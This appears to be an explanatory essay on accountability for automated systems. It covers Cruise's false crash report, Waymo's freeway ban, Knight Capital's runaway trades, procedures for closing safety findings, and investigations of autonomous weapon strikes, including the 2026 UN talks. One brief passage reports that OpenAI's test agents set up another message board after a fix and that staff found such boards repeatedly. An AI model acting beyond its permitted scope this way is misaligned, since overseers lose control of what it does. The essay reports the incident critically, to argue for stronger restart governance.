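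The most damaging question, however, was whether Cruise intended to mislead, and the firm found that the evidence so far did not establish this. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to one regulator while trying to hide it from another on the same day. It also disclosed some evidence to the contrary, including signs that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

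Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

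The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, though they don't quite contradict each other. The law firm concentrated on the meetings, while the charge concerned a written report, and companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial. But anyone who relied only on the commissioned review would have been too confident that Cruise had acted in good faith. The state commission had little else to rely on, because it rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024).

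The review was still useful, because most of what the public knows about those two days comes from it. Prosecutors also counted the internal investigation and its publication in Cruise's favour. Such leniency gives companies that were not candid at first a reason to be candid later.

### Waymo and a correction that did not hold

A regulator also has to find out whether a correction worked. In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, twice had to stop carrying passengers on freeways.

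| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | Waymo cars drive into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California; Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on US Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
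| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides in its other markets |

The California DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

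Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also quotes the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both sides may be right, because an average over every mile can be excellent while the cars remain dangerous to road workers in one uncommon situation. The average also cannot show whether Waymo has fixed that problem.

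The DMV's response was proportionate in that it left the cars on city streets, where it had not found this hazard, and barred them from the roads where it had. The limit still hurts Waymo. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that airport trips, which depend on highways, are a large part of the business Waymo hopes to win.

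An operator also has less excuse for a second failure. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether somebody could have foreseen it and what precautions they took. In April, Waymo might have argued that nobody expected its cars to misread a particular closure, but that argument is much weaker after a recall about closures.

### Knight Capital and a repair that made things worse

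Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out the causes in an order the following year.

A Knight technician had installed new trading code on only seven of the firm's eight servers, and no one checked the work. The new code reused a software switch that had activated a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that they had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

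Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers started running the old function too, and the losses grew faster.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls on orders leaving its systems and had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check an installation. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the company $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

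Knight had also learned too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, it had lost about $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real quotes. The company corrected that problem but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source.

### Closing a finding

Waymo's and Knight's troubles suggest that a forum should not close a finding just because the company has changed something. The table uses the helipad case to set out a procedure.

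| Step | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Name an owner | The head of route planning, who has the authority to ground the drones |
| Set a deadline | 30 days, during which the drones stay 500 metres from every hospital |
| Test that the fault is gone | The results of simulated deliveries in which the battery is low and the shortest route crosses a closed zone |
| Check for new faults | The results of all earlier tests, run again, and three months of data on emergency landings |
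| Close the finding | A decision by the aviation authority, with its reasons |

The owner should be one person, because each member of a committee can easily leave the work to the others. If the deadline passes, the temporary limit should stay in force automatically, so that the company loses something by delaying.

The test has to be big enough to detect the fault. Suppose the old planner crossed a closed zone in one out of every 200 deliveries of this kind. By the rule of three, 600 deliveries without a crossing would give 95% confidence that the new rate is no higher than the old one:

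3 ÷ 600 = 1 in 200

To show that the new planner is at least ten times better, the company would need 6,000 clean deliveries. These should include zones and weather that its engineers did not use while building the correction. Otherwise, the planner may pass the test even if it has only learned to avoid one helipad, rather than closed zones in general.

New faults often come from the correction. If a company changes its drones' route planner to avoid a hospital helipad, the longer routes use more battery, so more drones might run out of power and land in the street. The company would miss this if it counted only helipad crossings.

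The decision to restart needs the same care. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had fixed a vulnerability, tightened access and resumed its tests, but the agents then set up another message board. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that repairing a service can too easily become reason enough to carry on. He recommends that OpenAI's safety team weigh the findings of research and security staff before any restart and have the power to refuse it, and that the company record its reasons. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop tests and who can authorise resuming them.

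### Supervision that continues

Some faults appear only months after a finding is closed, so forums also need ways to keep monitoring a system. NHTSA's order for Cruise, a fairly thorough example, gave the company 60 days to submit a plan for better crash reporting. Every 90 days, Cruise also had to report the miles its cars had driven in each postcode area, important software updates, known traffic violations and its progress against its own safety benchmarks, including any that would require it to cut back its service. The two sides would meet every quarter, and Cruise would submit a final report on the status of every correction.

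The order was never properly tested because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after NHTSA issued it.

Other schemes apply to whole industries and don't wait for an incident:

- **Trading algorithms in the EU.** Since 2018, investment firms have had to assess and validate their trading systems every year. The firm's risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it where it has any, and senior management approves it. Each year the firm must also test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.
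- **High-risk AI in the EU.** Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Like the Act's other duties for such systems, this one has been put back to December 2027 at the earliest.
- **Frontier AI in Illinois.** A law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to do so.

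The European trading rules depend heavily on the firm's honesty and imagination, because its own staff carry out the assessment. The volume test would probably not have caught Knight's mistake, because the problem was old code on one server. The requirement that firms be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once would have been more useful, since it could have stopped the losses within a few minutes instead of 45.

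Article 72 has a different weakness, which is that much of the data about a system's performance belongs to the organisations that use it, and they may have little interest in telling a supplier about their own mistakes. Illinois will bring in outside auditors, but their audits will be limited by the access they get, and a developer that can replace its auditor will have some influence over what the auditor writes.

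A year is also a long time between checks. Waymo went from a pause to a recall, a return and a ban in about six months. Annual reviews are reasonable for governance and staffing, which change slowly, but a major software update should trigger its own check.

### Evidence that review improves performance

The best evidence comes from debriefs, in which people discuss a recent task and plan how to do better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, with 2,136 participants, mostly in military and medical training and similar settings. On average, scores were 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher with a debrief than without one. When they left out three unusually large results, the difference fell to 0.54.

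If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 means that the average participant who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who had none. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 25%, which matches the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, so it does not mean that participants did 25% more work or made 25% fewer errors.

This is a large effect for sessions that averaged 18 minutes, but 40 of the 46 samples involved simulated tasks. The six from real work gave a d of 0.56, which is encouraging but rests on only 348 participants. Many studies also did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the teams that held debriefs might have improved without them.

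A later meta-analysis of 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, found an effect size (d) of 0.79. It counted several kinds of training outcome, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An evidence summary by ACU, an Australian university, rates the effect of debriefs on healthcare performance as positive, but notes that results in the earlier meta-analysis varied a lot between studies of uneven quality.

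Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only non-punitive reviews as debriefs, so their results support reviews meant for learning but do not show whether fines improve performance.

Safety boards provide weaker evidence. Recipients have adopted roughly four-fifths of the recommendations the US National Transportation Safety Board has made over its history. That is a high share for a body that can't compel most of them to act, but it doesn't measure how many deaths the changes prevented, and some recipients would have made them anyway. Adoption can also take decades. The board began calling for automatic controls to prevent train collisions around 1970. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

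### How far the evidence carries over to machines

People who attend a debrief can apply its lesson to situations that nobody discussed. For a machine such as a route planner, engineers have to turn the lesson into new code, training or limits, and their change may be too narrow, as Knight's was after its loss in 2011. Effect sizes from human teams therefore can't predict how much a review will improve a machine.

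Machines have some advantages over human crews, though. The company can test a corrected planner on 6,000 simulated deliveries, more than any human crew would tolerate, and then update the whole fleet overnight. A bad correction can spread just as quickly and widely, so it is safer to update a small part of the fleet first.

The research on debriefs applies much more directly to the people who build and supervise these systems, since they are human teams too. At OpenAI, different groups of staff came across the agents' message boards in May and June 2026. A short joint debrief might have led somebody to ask why it kept happening.

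## Investigating the use of autonomous weapons

Waymo could fix its cars a second time when the first correction failed, but a military can't undo killing the wrong people. Investigators also have less evidence after an air strike than after a road crash. Some autonomous weapons explode on their targets, destroying any records they have not already transmitted. The site may be in enemy territory for months, and by the time investigators reach it, people have buried the dead and cleared the wreckage. Militaries keep sensor data and target lists secret, and the force that carried out the strike is often the one that investigates it.

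These problems are older than autonomous weapons. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The US military investigated itself and disciplined 16 people, but nobody faced criminal charges, on the grounds that the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by a standing international fact-finding commission, but the American and Afghan governments never gave the consent it needed. The military's investigators could still question the crew, but that would not have helped them explain the mistake if software had chosen the building.

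### What the law already requires

Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states must search for people suspected of "grave breaches", such as wilfully killing civilians, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. A protocol of 1977 adds a duty to suppress all other violations of the law of war. States can do this by disciplining a soldier, changing an order or improving training, so the duty applies even when nobody has committed a crime. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is bound by the conventions and by customary law.

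*Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) argues that a state can meet these duties only if it can trace what a weapon did back to the people who developed and used it. When an attack kills civilians, investigators have to be able to tell a technical failure from unlawful conduct. Besides the attacking state, the state where the attack happened, the International Criminal Court (ICC) or a fact-finding commission may also be entitled to investigate, depending on the case.

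Under the rule of proportionality, civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation, so militaries screen incidents in stages. The details differ between countries, but the usual order is roughly this:

| Step | What happens | What moves the case on |
|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | Analysts compare images from before and after the strike | Signs that the weapon hit civilians or the wrong object |
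| Incident report | The unit informs its superiors and secures the logs, video and orders | A credible account of unlawful harm |
| Fact-finding inquiry | Officers from outside the unit establish what happened, with legal advice | Reason to suspect a crime |
| Criminal investigation | Military police or prosecutors question suspects and gather evidence for a court | Enough evidence to charge someone |

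If investigators suspect a crime from the start, they should go straight to the last step.

The weakest step is probably the damage assessment, because its main purpose is to find out whether the attack worked. An analyst who sees a burnt-out truck where the weapon reported a rocket launcher may well record a success. A pilot might mention doubts about the target, but an autonomous weapon that misidentified it will report that everything went to plan. The first sign of trouble is therefore likely to come from relatives, journalists or aid workers. A military that wants to find its mistakes has to give these people somewhere to send their evidence and take it seriously.

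### What a commander knew or should have known

A commander who orders an attack on civilians is directly guilty of it. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine for crimes that subordinates commit without such an order. Under the ICC's statute, prosecutors must show that:

- the subordinates were under the commander's effective control, and the crime resulted from a failure to control them properly;
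- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to;
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.

Under the "should have known" standard, prosecutors do not have to prove what the commander knew. They can show instead what a commander doing the job properly would have found out. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test, which required that information available to the commander gave reason to suspect a crime.

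The difference could matter for autonomous weapons. Suppose a subordinate keeps sending a drone into towns, and an evaluation report warns that the drone can't tell civilians from soldiers there. If the report is unread in the commander's inbox, both tests may be met. If the commander never asked how the drone performed in towns, they may have had no information available to raise suspicion, and only the broader test would apply.

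A more basic limitation of command responsibility is that it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon cannot commit one. If the commander's subordinates acted lawfully and a software error caused the harm, the doctrine does not apply. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly over the decision to launch, but they would ordinarily have to prove intent or knowledge, which is much harder than proving that the commander should have known, as command responsibility allows.

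### What the SIPRI study found

The most useful study of these problems is *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It compares state responsibility, which covers breaches of the law by any of a state's agents, with individual criminal responsibility, which covers only certain serious violations. A state can therefore be responsible for a strike even when no court could convict anyone.

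Investigators may find it hard to establish even that a violation occurred, because governments disagree about what the law requires of people who use autonomous weapons. If governments have not settled how closely an operator must watch a drone, a reviewer can hardly say that an operator watched too little. It is also disputed whether an unintended strike on civilians puts the state in breach of the law.

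Tracing a violation to a person is difficult because many people contribute. An engineer, a procurement official and a commander might each make a small mistake that would have been harmless without the others. According to the study, it is unclear how such breaches should be linked, or when a developer's contribution would amount to taking part in a war crime. Boulanin and Bo suggest that states write down in advance a scheme of responsibility that sets out who should do what and where each person's role starts and ends.

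Intent is the hardest part to prove. Using an autonomous weapon is a war crime if the user intends to hit civilians or knows that the harm to them will be excessive. But lawyers disagree about a commander who knowingly takes a bad risk and hopes that no such harm results. The war crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition, and failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. Boulanin and Bo also ask whether an officer who sees that a weapon is about to harm civilians and doesn't call off the attack has deliberately attacked them.

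Autonomy could also make some investigations easier. A weapon can log what it detected and when, details that a frightened soldier can't reliably remember. But Bo and colleagues say the overall effect of autonomy on investigators' ability to trace conduct is not well understood.

They recommend that states clarify who must do what to comply with the law, share information about how they review weapons and investigate harmful incidents, and agree on concrete limits for autonomous weapons. The limits could cover technical features that would prevent investigators from tracing responsibility. Boulanin and Bo go a little further and suggest that these features might include machine-learning algorithms that nobody can explain. They say this describes the techniques then used in target recognition, so the rule would be very broad. It may also be stricter than investigators need, since replays can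 reveal a lot about opaque software.

### A strike on the wrong truck

Suppose a military sends an autonomous drone to search a rural district for truck-mounted rocket launchers and attack any it finds. After several hours, it fires at a truck carrying a well-drilling rig and kills three people. The damage assessment records the truck as a destroyed launcher. Two days later, the drilling company publishes photographs of the wreck.

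| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The stored images are distorted, and the software classifies a clear image of the rig correctly | The military, for its equipment; maintenance staff or the manufacturer if they ignored a known fault |
| Bad target profile | The images are clear, and the software repeatedly mistakes drilling rigs for launchers | The people who wrote, tested and approved the profile; the commander too, if warned |
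| Reckless order | The drone performed as its test report predicted, but the order sent it somewhere the report showed to be unsuitable | The commander, and any superior who approved the order |
| Unforeseeable event | Fighters had hidden a transmitter on the truck to imitate a launcher's radio, a trick that no earlier report mentions | The fighters; the military still owes an explanation |

To tell whether an error came from the sensor or the target profile, investigators need the stored images and an exact copy of the software. The order is easier to examine because it should be at headquarters, with the test report and the legal adviser's notes, even if the drone and everything on board are lost. But if the military keeps no such papers, or doesn't let investigators see them, they will have very little evidence when a drone is destroyed.

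Some arithmetic helps to judge the order. Suppose the tests showed that the software mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for launchers, and intelligence officers expected about 150 civilian trucks on these roads during a six-hour search. If each truck carries the same independent risk:

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

A commander could instead have waited for a scout to report a launcher and then limited the search to ten minutes. At the same rate of traffic, the drone would have passed about four civilian trucks:

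chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

The drone and its flaw are the same in both cases, but under the first order a mistake was almost certain. A commander who had seen both figures could not call the mistake unforeseeable, and a prosecutor might argue that a 95% chance amounts to knowledge. At 30%, the prosecutor could probably argue only recklessness, which most lawyers think is generally not enough to convict at the ICC. The commander could still face military discipline.

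The calculation would change if drilling rigs were the only objects the software mistook for launchers. Then the number of rigs in the district would matter, and the commander may not have known that rigs were a problem. If the engineers wrote a poor profile and the commander ignored the warning about it, both should be held accountable.

Investigators should be slow to accept that an event was unforeseeable, because everybody involved has a reason to say so. They should check intelligence reports from before the strike. For example, if another unit had warned of hidden transmitters a week earlier, investigators would need to find out who received the warning and why the drone flew anyway.

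### Whether to regulate these weapons or ban some of them

One side of the debate thinks that records, investigations and command responsibility can preserve accountability. On this view, a person can answer for launching an autonomous weapon, much as artillery officers answer for firing at targets they cannot see. Such weapons may also be more accurate than soldiers and leave better records. If so, more civilians would die under a ban, and investigators would have less evidence. In September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages for limiting harm and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

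The other side replies that a later inquiry can establish that nobody made a judgement, but by then it is too late to make one. The law of war requires attackers to spare a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so somebody has to recognise such a soldier at the time. If a machine fires on him, he doesn't get the consideration he was owed, even if the log is perfect and the commander is honest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told a UN meeting in March that meaningful accountability is only possible with meaningful human control.

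In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not carry a significant risk of violations. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time.

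Much of the disagreement is about facts:

- **How well the user can predict the strike.** In ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the organisation says users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. That is a fair description of a six-hour search for trucks. It's much less true of a system on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles.
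- **Whether machines can recognise surrender and injury.** If they could do so more reliably than soldiers, the argument from violations would lose much of its force.
- **Whether the evidence will reach anyone independent.** A log is worth little to the victims if only the attacking force can read it. Verdiesen's framework already found that no outside institution watches the weapon during use.
- **Whether anybody will be prosecuted.** The case for relying on command responsibility is weak if forces rarely investigate their own commanders.

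Better evidence on these points would not end the dispute, because some people think a human must make the decision to kill. They would reject a machine that chooses which people to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The case for a ban looks strongest for weapons that target people, because the legality of an attack often depends on one person's condition at one moment. Regulation is more plausible for weapons that defend against missiles or attack radars at sea, since the user can know most of what matters before launch. The drone that searches for trucks falls in between. If it searches briefly next to a confirmed launcher, the commander still makes a real decision and can answer for it, but in the six-hour search the software makes much of that decision.

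### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019, its expert group agreed on guiding principles, including that states must ensure accountability, partly by using these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. SIPRI's researchers point out that nobody has settled what such a chain looks like for an autonomous weapon.

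The group then spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The way the drafts treated traceability is discouraging for anyone who expects to investigate a strike. At an early meeting in 2026, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The language was back by the summer, and the ICRC's August paper urged states to keep a paragraph requiring that the functioning of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final report, adopted on 4 September, dropped all four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report also lost its references to design and development, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening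 the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

The report kept some useful provisions. The group's chair told states in September that it requires human judgement and control, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That last requirement would help a reviewer judge whether a commander understood the risk, but it would be less useful for finding out why a particular weapon fired, which was the purpose of traceability.

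The report's description of an autonomous weapon could also complicate investigations, because it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a network in which one sensor finds a target, another component confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing from attack to attack. Investigators would first have to work out which components made up the weapon in the attack under review, and then collect records from each.

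In November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold, who supports a treaty, reports that an earlier draft said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were removed after Russia objected.

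The experts have two years. They will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that any single country can block an agreement under the consensus rule. A requirement to keep traceable records would face the same obstacle, even though it would ban nothing. But a government doesn't need a treaty to require its own arms suppliers to keep such records, and its existing duty to investigate war crimes already gives it a reason to do so.
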